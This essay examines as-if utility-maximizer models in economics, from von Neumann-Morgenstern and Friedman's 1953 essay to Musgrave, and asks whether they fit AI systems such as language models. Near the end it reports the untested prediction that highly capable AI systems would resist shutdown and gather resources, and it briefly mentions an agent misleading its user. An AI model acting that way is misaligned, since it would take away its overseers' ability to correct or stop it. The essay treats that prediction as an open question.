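# As-if rationality in economics and what it implies for modelling AI systems as utility maximizers

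## As-if models of people, firms and AI systems

An as-if model in economics describes a person, firm or other system as following a procedure that it may not actually follow. The procedure is usually maximization, in which a consumer picks the best basket of goods she can afford and a firm picks the most profitable output. Economists who use such models claim that consumers choose approximately what the calculation would select, but seldom believe that consumers do the calculation. Milton Friedman gave the practice its best-known defense in 1953, when he argued that economists should judge a model by its predictions, and economists and philosophers have argued over it ever since.

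Many writers on artificial intelligence use the same kind of model. To predict what an AI system will do, or to reason about systems that nobody has built yet, they assume an ideal agent that has fixed, consistent preferences and chooses whatever best satisfies them. The long debate among economists is relevant to whether that assumption is sound, because economists have already had to work out what an as-if claim asserts, what would count against it, and when a false assumption does no harm.

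### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the option chosen always has the highest number available. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3, she always chooses the available destination with the highest number. The numbers 0, 3 and 500 would work equally well, because they represent only her ranking. They do not measure pleasure and cannot be compared with another person's numbers.

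Most decisions have uncertain results, and a ranking of the possible outcomes is not enough to make them. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so the size of the gaps between utilities has to be meaningful, as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it at home.

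John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an earlier idea of Frank Ramsey's, used choices among lotteries to measure how far apart a person's options are in utility. Suppose a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

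### Four axioms and a money pump

All this presumes that the traveler's preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in 1944, set out the conditions under which they do:

- Completeness: of any two options, the chooser likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: a chooser who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
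- Independence: a chooser who likes B at least as much as A keeps that ranking when both come mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

Each of these axioms can be disputed. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is just a choice, since the chooser has to do something. But if a preference is a judgment, a person may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty. The first reading is tempting for AI systems, because anyone can record their outputs and it is unclear what their judgments would be. Critics of continuity ask whether there are any odds at which you would risk your life for $10. Most people say no, but they do cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. People violate independence in some of the most famous experiments in the field.

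The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to a chooser with inconsistent preferences but together leave the chooser worse off for certain. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a candidate for a university post in 1955 and three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because a step in rank is worth more to him than $500, but he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is worth more to him than two steps in rank. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

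A candidate who knew the dean's whole plan could escape it by stopping at C. He would see that taking B leads to paying for A at the last step, and he prefers C to A at a price. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. First the dean asks for a small fee to leave the candidate with A and close the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if he refuses B, the dean offers C. If he refuses everything, he keeps A for nothing. The candidate reasons backward from the last offer, where he would take C over A, so refusing B means ending up with C. He prefers B to C, so refusing the first offer means ending up with B. He prefers A to B even after the small fee, so he pays it at the start, although he knows the whole plan and could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

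This version has its own assumptions, chiefly that the candidate judges each offer only by what he can still reach from that point. Gustafsson defends it, and also finds money pumps against violations of completeness and independence. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. But even a flawless money pump is only a vulnerability, and people can go years without meeting anyone who exploits theirs, just as the candidate loses his $60 only if there is a dean to exploit him.

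### What the theorem licenses

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. Because of results like this, called representation theorems, we can describe anyone whose choices obey the axioms as if they were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. This description leaves open how the person arrived at the choices. An actuary with a spreadsheet, a gambler with a fixed habit and a program that looks up its answers in a table could all make the same choices, and the same function would describe all three. Telling them apart requires a process model, which describes the steps that lead to a choice.

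*Three kinds of 'as-if' claims* (Lehtinen 2013) points out that someone who conscientiously multiplies utilities by probabilities may still violate the axioms by making arithmetic mistakes. A person who satisfies the axioms, meanwhile, need not have been trying to maximize anything. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Lehtinen discusses, calls it the "causal utility fallacy" to think that a person picks an option because its utility is greater. On the modern definition, the option is assigned the greater utility because the person prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection from several philosophers, that a person who can be described as an expected-utility maximizer with coherent beliefs can also be described as a non-maximizer with incoherent ones. Both descriptions fit the same choices, so the choices alone can't show which is correct.

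### Three uses of the model, four meanings of "as if"

People use ideal-agent models in at least three ways: to predict what someone will do, to explain why, and to advise on what to do. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, compare an economic model to an architect's scale model of a town square, which may depict the square as it is or as the architect would like it to be, and you cannot tell which from the model alone. They also retell a story about Leonard Savage and his axioms for rational choice. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage a pair of choices, and Savage's answers violated his own axioms. The next day he replied that the axioms could help him correct such mistakes, so he kept the theory as advice even though it had failed to describe his own choices.

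Prediction also differs from explanation. Suppose an economist finds that utility maximization fits the way people buy groceries. Gilboa and colleagues observe that it takes a leap of faith to apply the model to people's choice of careers on that evidence alone. An economist who understands that the model amounts to transitive choice can at least ask whether career choices are likely to be transitive. Gilboa and colleagues think the purpose of explanation is to prepare for problems that nobody has posed yet. Someone modeling an AI system needs to know whether the model is being used to predict, explain or advise, since good advice about how a system ought to choose is not evidence of how it does choose.

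Lehtinen distinguishes "A behaves as if it were B" from "A is B", which a speaker using the as-if form does not vouch for. He finds that speakers use the as-if form to assert different things.

Sometimes the speaker knows that the as-if claim is false. An economist may write that people behave as if they optimize, while believing that they do not, because the result she cares about would be the same either way. Sometimes the claim is true enough because the forces it leaves out are weak. A stone falls as if it were in a vacuum because air resistance barely affects it, but a feather does not. In other cases the claim describes the behavior correctly but the psychology is invented. Friedman's expert billiards player shoots as if he knew the physics, and Lehtinen's voters behave as if they had computed their candidates' chances from numerical signals, which no real voter does. Lehtinen argues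 that the voting model is good because voters do weigh how likely each candidate is to win against how much they care, and the invented arithmetic captures that weighing. When Binmore uses the phrase "she chooses as though maximizing", he means only that her choices are consistent, and he makes no claim about her psychology.

Lehtinen's examples include voters, firms, gases and a thermostat, but the classification also applies to software. The sentence "this shopping agent behaves as if it maximized its user's expected utility" can mean four things. It may mean that the agent does not maximize expected utility but market prices will be the same as if it did, which can be checked by rerunning the market model with clumsier agents. It may mean that stray influences, such as the order in which a website lists its products, are too weak to matter, which an experimenter can test by shuffling the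 list. It may mean that the agent's purchases match a maximizer's although it does no such calculation, in which case the speaker needs to explain why they match. Or it may mean only that the purchases satisfy the axioms. Refuting one of these claims may not refute the other three. Lehtinen insists that none of the four explains by itself why the behavior occurs.

### Language models, and the case for treating AI as economic man

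Some AI systems are maximizers without any "as if", such as a program that sets a warehouse's stock levels by maximizing a written formula for expected profit. The language models behind today's chatbots are built differently. A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights, which takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training repeatedly compares those probabilities with what came next in real text, computes a score for the error (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Developers then train the network further by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks approve of. They choose the text, the loss and the rewards, but they do not write goals into the network. This is partly because nobody can write out what people care about as a formula, and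 partly because the weights are just numbers, and nobody can read a list of aims off them or edit one in. Developers do write instructions for a model in ordinary language, but training determines how it responds to them.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) lists loss functions and reward functions among the AI equivalents of utility functions. The comparison is fair for the training procedure, which does push the loss down. But the loss ranks sets of weights during training, whereas a utility function for the finished system would rank the results of its actions. A network produced by minimizing a loss need not itself minimize or maximize anything.

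The proposal to treat AI systems as ideal agents has several sources. Naudé quotes the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who wrote in 2015 that AI researchers aim to build "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational chooser of economics textbooks, and suggested calling it *machina economicus*. He also quotes Marcus Hutter's claim that every task requiring intelligence can be formulated as maximizing some expected utility, and relies on Stephen Omohundro's argument that self-improving systems will find and remove their own irrationalities. In an earlier paper, *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Naudé asked who would want to design an agent that makes irrational decisions. Perhaps nobody would, but the finished agent may still differ from what its designer wanted.

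Naudé himself argues that AI systems may resemble economic man more closely than people do. People fall short of the ideal because they have limited computing power and cognitive biases. AI systems have more computing power and can unlearn biases, and he expects that programmed error correction will "inevitably drive them" toward the ideal. They never fully reach it, because computation always uses resources. He borrows a formula that subtracts a penalty for processing information from expected utility, so even an agent with limited computing power is still maximizing. His best evidence is a 2021 study by Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy, who modeled image-classifying networks as utility maximizers that face a penalty for acquiring information, and predicted the performance of 200 such networks with an accuracy above 94%. The as-if model was useful here, on a task with one clear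 score.

This falls well short of establishing the general claim. Naudé cites Omohundro's reasoning to support the claim that AI systems unlearn biases, but reports no test of it. His statement of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem also omits the independence axiom, without which an agent can have complete and transitive preferences and still not maximize expected utility. A network trained on human writing may well pick up human mistakes, which weakens his suggestion that choosing non-human agents screens them out.

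Naudé does limit the claim, holding that expected utility theory suits only what Savage called small worlds, where a decision maker can always consider the possible consequences of a choice in advance. In a large world, some possibilities can't be considered until they arise. Naudé places all the AI systems of 2023 in small worlds, including chatbots. That is easier to accept for a chess program than for a chatbot, which must answer whatever its users type.

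Other economists are split on how rational AI systems are. Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), say there is too little evidence on how AI systems behave, and that the existing evidence suggests their economic rationality leaves much to be desired. They add that findings about current models may not hold for later ones. By contrast, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) uses language-model agents as the participants in an experimental market and treats their rationality as an advantage, because it keeps human quirks from affecting the outcome. Both positions rest on tests of how consistently language models choose, and those tests have had mixed results.

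Anyone who proposes to model a particular AI system as a utility maximizer therefore needs to say what the model is supposed to predict and how accurately. They also need to say which of its false assumptions concern things too small to matter, which restrict it to certain conditions, and which are first approximations to be replaced later. Competition is supposed to remove or correct firms that depart from maximizing, so they need to ask whether anything similar acts on AI systems. They need to check whether the system's choices pass a test of consistency, which people often fail and which experimenters have now given to language models. Even if the model fits every choice so far, they need a reason to expect it to fit under untested conditions.

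## Stating what the model must predict: Friedman's 1953 argument

### The quarrel over marginal cost

Economists before the Second World War taught that a firm should expand as long as one more unit brings in more money than it costs to make. They called the extra cost of that unit its marginal cost and the extra income its marginal revenue, and profit is greatest where the two are equal. If selling one more chair would raise a workshop's income by $30 and its costs by $25, the workshop gains $5 by making the chair. By the same reasoning, a firm hires workers until the last one adds only as much income as he costs, so it should employ fewer when wages rise.

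In 1939 two Oxford economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, reported what businessmen had told them about setting prices. Most said they worked out the average cost of a unit, including a share of the overheads, and added a customary margin, rather than using marginal analysis. In 1946 Richard Lester, an American labor economist, mailed questionnaires to manufacturers, who told him that they hired according to how much they could sell and that wages had little to do with it. Lester thought it impractical for the manager of a complicated plant even to attempt the marginal calculations.

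Fritz Machlup answered Lester in the *American Economic Review*. They argued there until March 1947, and other economists continued the debate into 1948. Machlup compared the businessman to a driver overtaking a truck. A theorist would describe the maneuver using the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the car's possible acceleration, while the driver judges the road by eye and passes.

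Twenty years later Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, complained that readers had missed an implication of the analogy. If fog comes down, the theory of overtaking predicts that traffic will slow, but not by how much. It can't be used to work out how fast traffic was moving before the fog or how fast a certain Mr. X drives, and it offers only a presumption about how he will react. The theory also needs a large number of cars. If only a few are out, their drivers may all be skilled and confident, and the fog may change nothing, so predicting what they will do requires studying those drivers. Machlup thought the quarrel had ended in a draw, with marginal analysis still in the textbooks and its rivals in the journals. The rivals' best hopes lay in industries with few firms and weak competition.

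Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, thought that most of the participants should have asked whether prices, output and hiring move as the theory implies, rather than whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost. Suppose a landlord doubles the rent on the chair workshop. A businessman who prices at average cost plus a margin passes the rent on. A profit maximizer leaves his price alone, at least at first, because the rent does not change the cost of one more chair. An economist can see which happens without asking the businessman what he was thinking. Lester had offered some evidence of this kind, on how employment responded to American minimum-wage laws and to a German employment plan, and Friedman noted that only one short reply, by George Stigler, took it up.

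Friedman also wanted theories that evidence could contradict. R. A. Gordon, one of Lester's allies, had written of an "irresistible tendency" to price at average cost, but allowed that firms cut prices slightly to meet competition and raise them when buyers are plentiful. Friedman asked what evidence could ever contradict that. He had the same worry about his own side, and wrote that Machlup came perilously close to turning marginal analysis into a tautology. He thought part of economic theory is properly a tautology, a filing system with headings such as "supply" and "demand" that help to sort the facts, but that economists can't predict anything from the headings alone.

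### A ball, a feather and an airplane

Friedman's best-known illustration is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body falls *s* = ½*gt*² feet in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32 feet per second per second, so a fall of 144 feet takes three seconds. The formula gives very nearly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though air presses on the ball at about 15 pounds per square inch. For a feather, it gives a time that is far too short.

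Friedman argued that we cannot tell in advance when the formula will work by checking how far the air pressure is from zero. Fifteen pounds per square inch is also 2,160 pounds per square foot, or 0.0075 tons per square inch, and none of these numbers is large or small in itself. He then imagined a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet. The air there is thinner than at street level, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth, yet the formula is less accurate. It predicts that the ball will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and will then be moving at 800 feet per second and still accelerating. A real ball takes noticeably longer and stops accelerating well before it reaches the ground.

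Friedman's essay contains several conditions that popular accounts usually omit when they reduce it to the slogan that assumptions do not matter if the predictions come out right. One is that a hypothesis must specify where its formula works. Friedman called this specification an essential part of the hypothesis, and the part most likely to change as experience accumulates. For example, the hypothesis that bodies fall as if in a vacuum is incomplete unless it specifies which bodies and from what height.

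A claim that the formula works must also state how much error is acceptable, because no measured time ever matches the formula exactly. Friedman gave two standards. The economist can compare the error with that of a rival theory that is equally acceptable on other grounds. Or, if a more accurate theory exists but is harder or more expensive to use, he can weigh the gain in accuracy against the extra effort or expense. The formula, which ignores air resistance, is accurate enough for an engineer who wants to know when a dropped hammer will land but useless to one who designs parachutes.

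### Leaves, a billiard player and a firm

Friedman moved from physics to economics with a hypothesis about trees. He supposed that leaves are positioned as if each one sought to maximize the sunlight it receives, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any vacant position. The hypothesis implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and that the difference shrinks or disappears on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the south side. Leaves don't know physics and can't move around, but the hypothesis is only about where leaves are dense, and its predictions about that are correct.

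Friedman argued that a hypothesis must be judged on the class of phenomena it is meant to explain. His example was the hypothesis that leaves are arranged as if each sought to maximize its sunlight. Finding trees with their leaves crowded into the shade would refute this hypothesis, but showing that leaves have no intentions would not. Friedman admitted that he did not know where the hypothesis would stop working, but he expected the limits to depend on things like the kind of tree and the soil, not on the leaves' mathematical ability.

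Defenders of as-if models tend to forget that Friedman favored a different account of the leaves, in which sunlight helps them grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun. He preferred it because it belongs to a more general theory that covers many other facts about plants, not because its assumptions are more realistic. The theory's success with those other facts is indirect evidence for what it implies about trees. He needed a reason like this to choose between hypotheses, because he held that if one fits the available evidence, infinitely many do. For example, if a tax on a good raises its price by exactly the amount of the tax, competition and monopoly can both explain that, given suitable costs and demand. Economists choose among such hypotheses by simplicity and fruitfulness, and he conceded that the choice is to some extent arbitrary.

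Friedman's first example involving people was an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the balls' paths, judged the angles exactly and calculated at lightning speed. Asked how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. We trust the hypothesis because a player who could not reach roughly the results that the formulas give would not be an expert, and nobody would use the formulas to predict a beginner's shots.

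Friedman finally applied the argument to firms, proposing that under a wide range of circumstances they behave as if they were seeking to maximize their expected returns and knew all the costs and demand they needed to know. He argued that firms that behave otherwise tend to lose resources and disappear, a selection argument that needs closer examination. He thought it more important that economists had applied the hypothesis to particular problems many times without contradiction. He admitted that this evidence is very hard to document, because it is scattered through memoranda and articles whose writers were trying to solve a problem rather than test the theory.

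That admission weakens the case. An economist who uses a hypothesis to solve a problem may not notice when it fails, or may blame something else when he does. Friedman treated the long use of the hypothesis, and the lack of any widely accepted alternative, as strong indirect testimony. But we would see both even if economists were merely attached to the hypothesis.

### Success for one purpose

American steel and cement producers once quoted delivered prices made up of a price at an agreed location plus freight from there, wherever the goods actually came from, so a buyer got the same quotation from every seller. Friedman used this practice, called basing-point pricing, to show that an assumption that serves one purpose may fail another.

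Suppose an economist assumes that firms seek the highest returns they can get, by monopoly if possible, and infers that they will tend to set up basing-point systems when sellers are few, freight is expensive, demand shifts from place to place and the law forbids open price agreements. If he finds basing-point pricing under those conditions, his assumption is good enough for predicting markets. A prosecutor wants to know whether the firms have conspired in restraint of trade, so he will look for letters and memoranda. The assumption that firms built the system deliberately to collude may or may not predict what he finds. Friedman said that success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. He thought one success should still raise our confidence in the other, by an amount that depends on how closely related we judge the two to be, but he said it is hard to state how much.

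Friedman's cigarette example shows that a model can suit one question about a group of firms and fail badly on another. To predict how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect retail prices, he was willing to treat the manufacturers as perfect competitors, each selling an identical product and too small to affect the price. During the Second World War, the government capped cigarette prices while costs were presumably rising. Perfect competitors would have produced less, but the manufacturers largely kept to the legal price and produced substantially more. Friedman thought they did so because each wanted to keep its market share and the value of its brand.

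Friedman added that economists would doubtless have known beforehand not to use the competitive model there, but he gave no rule by which they would have known. He said that the rules for applying a model are never complete, and that people learn to judge such cases only through experience in the right scientific surroundings. That may well be true of cigarettes, but it is less reassuring for cases where nobody has had the experience.

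### Samuelson, Nagel and Simon

Three replies to the essay, all from one session of the American Economic Association, appeared in print in 1963. Paul Samuelson named its central claim the F-twist. In the basic version, the realism of a theory's assumptions is irrelevant to its worth as long as some of its consequences hold well enough. In the extreme version, unrealistic assumptions are a merit.

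Samuelson objected that every theory implies its own assumptions, since any statement implies itself. So if all of a theory's consequences are true, its assumptions are true as well. If only some of the consequences are true, he saw no reason to excuse the false ones, and thought a scientist should keep the true part and discard the rest. Machlup replied that a theory reduced to a list of its correct results is no longer a theory, because it doesn't explain what connects them. Friedman's essay suggests another answer. A physicist who knows that the vacuum formula fails for feathers can still use it for balls dropped from roofs. But this answer works only for someone who already knows which consequences are false.

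Friedman did make the extreme claim that, in general, the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic its assumptions. He meant that an important hypothesis explains much by little, so it leaves out most of the circumstances. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, takes this literally and asks why an even better theory would not assume infinite air pressure, or firms that try to maximize their losses. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, objects that Friedman had already ruled this out in a footnote, where he said that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory. The footnote does answer the example of the loss-maximizing firm, but readers who wanted to justify any assumption they liked have often overlooked it.

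The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished three things people mean when they call an assumption unrealistic. It may be incomplete, as every description is. It may be false, or very improbable on the evidence. Or it may describe a pure case, like a perfect vacuum, that never quite occurs but that scientists connect with real cases by further rules. Friedman ridiculed the demand for realism by imagining a theory of the wheat market that listed the color of each trader's eyes. His example answers the complaint that a theory is incomplete, but it doesn't defend a false assumption. Mäki similarly notes that no theory contains the whole truth, though a theory might contain nothing but the truth. Lester complained that the theory was false about managers, so Friedman's example doesn't answer him.

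Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organizations make decisions, thought scientists tolerate false assumptions because conclusions drawn from ideal conditions are approximately right when real conditions are close enough to them. He called this continuity of approximation and thought Friedman's essay had missed it. On this view, unreality is a necessary evil that scientists should keep small, and they should investigate whether it is small. Simon also pointed out that economists could not directly observe whether a firm's price maximized its profit, so he wanted them to study how businessmen decide and rebuild the theory of markets on what they found.

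The ball dropped from an airplane is consistent with Simon's principle, even though thinner air brought a worse prediction. Closeness to the ideal depends on the drag on the ball compared with its weight, not on air pressure alone. Drag grows with speed, so a ball that has fallen for 20 seconds is further from the ideal than one that has just left a roof. Using the principle therefore requires a theory of the air, to know which quantity has to be small. Friedman's caution was sound here, because someone with only the vacuum formula and a pressure gauge would have wrongly expected the formula to work better at altitude.

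### A realist essay, or a Weberian one

Many readers have taken Friedman for an instrumentalist, someone who regards theories as tools for prediction that are neither true nor false. Mark Blaug (2009), in *The debate over F53 after fifty years*, observes that much of Friedman's essay is easier to follow if one remembers that he was responding to surveys of businessmen, a context that lost its relevance over time. Friedman did little to settle whether he was an instrumentalist, since he decided early on not to reply to critics.

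Mäki argues that the essay mixes several positions, and that one can rebuild it as a realist one, in which theories isolate real causes and leave the others out. Friedman compared profit maximization to the vacuum, which Mäki thinks is a mistake. Assuming a vacuum means setting air resistance to zero, so the counterpart for a firm would be setting every motive other than profit to zero, including fairness, security and reputation. The desire for profit corresponds to gravity, the force that the theory keeps. A physicist can admit that there is air and still believe in gravity, and in the same way an economist can admit that managers have other motives and still believe that they want profit. Friedman's leaves do not fit this account because they have no desire for sunlight that a theory could isolate, so Mäki leaves them out of his version.

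Hoyningen-Huene traces Friedman's essay to the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal types are deliberately one-sided pictures, found nowhere in reality, that help a researcher see what matters in a real case. One of them was a market with free competition and strictly rational conduct. Friedman never cited Weber, but he used the phrase "ideal types" six times, and in 1935 or 1936 he attended a seminar in which the Chicago economist Frank Knight went through Weber's *Economy and Society* line by line. This evidence is circumstantial, though there is a fair amount of it. Hoyningen-Huene also counted 73 uses of "assumption" or "assumptions" in the essay, about half of them in quotation marks. He concludes that the word in quotation marks means a device whose user is not committed to its truth.

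He then finds two such devices that the essay conflates. In idealization, the modeler keeps a real cause, simplifies it and drops the others, as with the falling ball. The modeler can gradually reverse this by adding air friction and then the slight variation of gravity with height. In substitution, the modeler replaces a real cause with an unreal one that has about the same effect. The leaves, the billiard player and the calculating firm are all substitutions. Hoyningen-Huene finds a respectable parallel in physics, where the liquid drop model treats the nucleus of an atom as a continuous fluid. Physicists know that the nucleus consists of particles, but they used the model because it predicted well enough and they had nothing better. Small corrections cannot turn the fluid into a set of particles, so the model cannot be gradually made realistic as an idealization can.

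His reading explains more of the essay than Mäki's does. It also shows that the examples of the leaves, the billiard player and the firm each substitute an unreal cause for a real one, and so need some argument that the two have the same effects. In all three cases, Friedman sketches an argument from selection, in which bad leaves, bad players and bad firms are eliminated.

Neither author discusses AI, but the distinction applies to it. Naudé, for example, describes a language model as a maximizer of expected utility and adds a penalty for processing information. He is treating the description as an idealization that he can correct step by step. If the network does nothing like weighing utilities, the description is a substitution. Extra terms may then improve its fit without bringing it closer to what the network does, and the modeler still needs a reason why the description and the network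 should agree.

### What can be checked now

Friedman's conditions carry over most easily to the routine choices of systems that exist. Some utility function fits any consistent set of bookings, so "the agent maximizes its user's utility" is not yet a hypothesis about an AI agent that books flights. A testable version is that, on domestic trips with up to 50 flights to choose from, the agent picks the flight with the lowest total of fare plus $20 per hour of travel at least nine times in ten. This specifies the class of phenomena, the range and the error allowed. A tester can check it against new bookings or old records they have not examined, since Friedman counted a statement about the past as a prediction if the person making it did not know the answer.

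The formula's predictions should also be compared with those of a simpler rule. Suppose the formula predicts 92 of 100 bookings correctly, and the rule "take the cheapest nonstop flight" predicts 91. The formula then adds very little for domestic trips. It might still be worth keeping if it also predicted the agent's hotel bookings, which the simple rule doesn't cover. For the 2021 study of image-classifying networks that Naudé cites, we would likewise need to know how well a plain extrapolation from the networks' past scores would have done.

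A developer who wants to know what the agent will do with a certain list of flights can usually give it the list and see, an option Friedman's economists never had. The result is about as accurate as a prediction can be. The utility model is then useful only if it takes less computation than running the agent, or if it summarizes thousands of cases in one line. The easier a system is to run, the less developers need the as-if model, so the model is most tempting for systems that nobody can run yet.

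Machlup's fog example applies here too, with a complication. He restricted marginal analysis to the effects of a change on large numbers of drivers, partly because one driver's peculiarities do not show up in the traffic as a whole. But if a million copies of one booking agent share a quirk, such as favoring the airline at the top of the page, the quirk affects the whole market. A modeler who relies on large numbers therefore needs to check that the systems differ from one another.

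A modeler also cannot assume that being nearly right at each step makes an agent nearly right at the end. An agent that takes the maximizing action 99% of the time, independently at each step, follows the maximizer's path through all of a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Simon's continuity holds for a grocery order, where one wrong item affects only that item, but it can fail for a long computer program, where one wrong line may ruin the result.

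The purpose for which a model is judged also has to stay fixed. An airline forecasting demand may find the utility model of the booking agent adequate. A regulator may want to know whether the agent would mislead its user to get a cheaper fare, and would look in its logs for signs of that. She is in the same position as the prosecutor with his letters and memoranda, and would learn little from a good forecast of bookings.

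### What cannot be checked yet

Some of the most consequential uses of the ideal-agent model concern AI systems far more capable than any that exist. Omohundro, for example, argues that self-improving systems will find and remove their own irrationalities. Someone who accepts this may predict that such systems will resist being switched off or gather resources, because both would help a maximizer achieve almost any goal.

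Friedman's defense gives such predictions little support. He excused false assumptions on the ground that a model's predictions had been compared with experience, and these have not been. On his account, people learn where a model works from its failures, as they did with the feather, so nobody can say where this one works. Comparing rival hypotheses does not help either, because the hypothesis that highly capable systems become maximizers and the hypothesis that they stay a loose collection of skills and habits may predict the same bookings today. The maximizer hypothesis is simpler, but Friedman called the choice between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well partly arbitrary. For firms, he could at least point to decades of use without contradiction, however poorly documented, but nobody has used the model on highly capable systems.

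Friedman foresaw cases in which no satisfactory test would be possible in the near future. He wrote that the judgment must then rest on the inadequate evidence available, and he described two kinds of indirect evidence that could inform it.

An assumption can have implications for another class of phenomena that we can observe. If greater capability pushes systems toward consistent maximizing, then among existing systems, the more capable ones should choose more consistently than the less capable. Experimenters can test that now. The results would be evidence about the systems in question only to the extent that existing systems resemble them, but existing systems are a much closer comparison than firms or billiard players.

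A hypothesis can also gain support from the success of similar hypotheses. Friedman's example was the claim that employers discriminate less by race or religion in more competitive industries. Economists found it plausible because assuming that people single-mindedly pursue money had worked for many of their other problems. Sociologists were more suspicious because that motive played a smaller part in their own successful theories. Friedman thought neither group's background was conclusive. A similar division is likely over AI. People trained in economics or decision theory have often seen the ideal-agent model succeed, while engineers may have spent years watching neural networks fail in odd ways. Both groups can reasonably start from their own experience, but neither has any experience with the systems they disagree about.

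Evidence from existing systems is the more useful of the two kinds, particularly if experimenters record the size of the errors as well as the number of successes. Someone who drops balls from the tenth floor, then the fiftieth, then the hundredth will find the vacuum formula a little further off each time, and can learn that it will fail at 30,000 feet without going up in an airplane. A modeler who finds that the utility model's errors shrink as systems grow more capable has some reason to extend it to more capable systems. If the errors grow, or if they shrink on short tasks and grow on long ones, the modeler has reason to doubt that extension.

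## Sorting the assumptions: Musgrave's three kinds

Every ideal-agent model rests on assumptions that are false of the system it describes, and a modeler needs to know which of them will make its predictions wrong. The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought economists had trouble working this out because they used the word "assumption" for three different kinds of claim. In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (1981), he answered Friedman by separating them.

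### One sentence, three claims

Musgrave's example was the sentence "assume that the budget is balanced". *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) sets out the three things an economist may mean by it. If she is making a negligibility assumption, she means that whether the government balances its budget makes no detectable difference to what she is studying. If she is making a domain assumption, she means that her conclusions apply if the budget is balanced, and she leaves open what happens when the government runs a deficit. If she is making a heuristic assumption, she means that she will suppose a balanced budget for now and bring in deficits later.

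The assumption in Friedman's example of falling bodies can also be any of the three kinds. An engineer who says "there is no air resistance" before dropping a hammer from a roof is claiming that the air changes the time of the fall too little to matter. A physicist who says it may mean only that her formula holds in a vacuum. A teacher may say it in the first week of a course and add air resistance in the second. Timing the hammer would test the engineer's claim but not the physicist's. To refute hers, someone would have to show that bodies in a vacuum don't fall as the formula predicts. The teacher is wrong if the second week's formula comes no closer to the measured times than the first week's.

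Musgrave's readers disagree about how he thought a negligibility assumption could be tested. According to Nurmi, in *The F-Twist and the Evaluation of Political Institutions*, Musgrave agreed with Friedman that the only way is to test the whole theory that contains it. According to Caamaño Alegre, he held that assumptions can be tested independently of the theory. Whether a separate test is possible depends largely on whether anyone can vary the factor assumed to be negligible. Economists can't abolish a government to see what happens to prices, so they usually have to compare a complete theory with the historical record. A physicist can time the same ball in air and in a vacuum without using any formula. AI developers are closer to the physicist, because they can reword a request, keep everything else the same, and count how many of the system's choices change.

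### Do better theories need falser assumptions?

Musgrave argued that Friedman's dictum, that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions, is false of all three kinds.

It is a mistake to judge a negligibility assumption by its literal wording. "The economy is closed" is false of almost every country, since almost every country trades with others, but "foreign trade has too little effect on inflation to matter here" may still be true. If a theory ignores many things and predicts well, its negligibility assumptions are largely true.

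Musgrave concluded, contrary to Friedman, that the more unrealistic a theory's domain assumptions are, the less testable and therefore less significant the theory is. A theory that applies only to countries with balanced budgets covers few cases, and one that applies only to countries without governments may have no cases to test it on.

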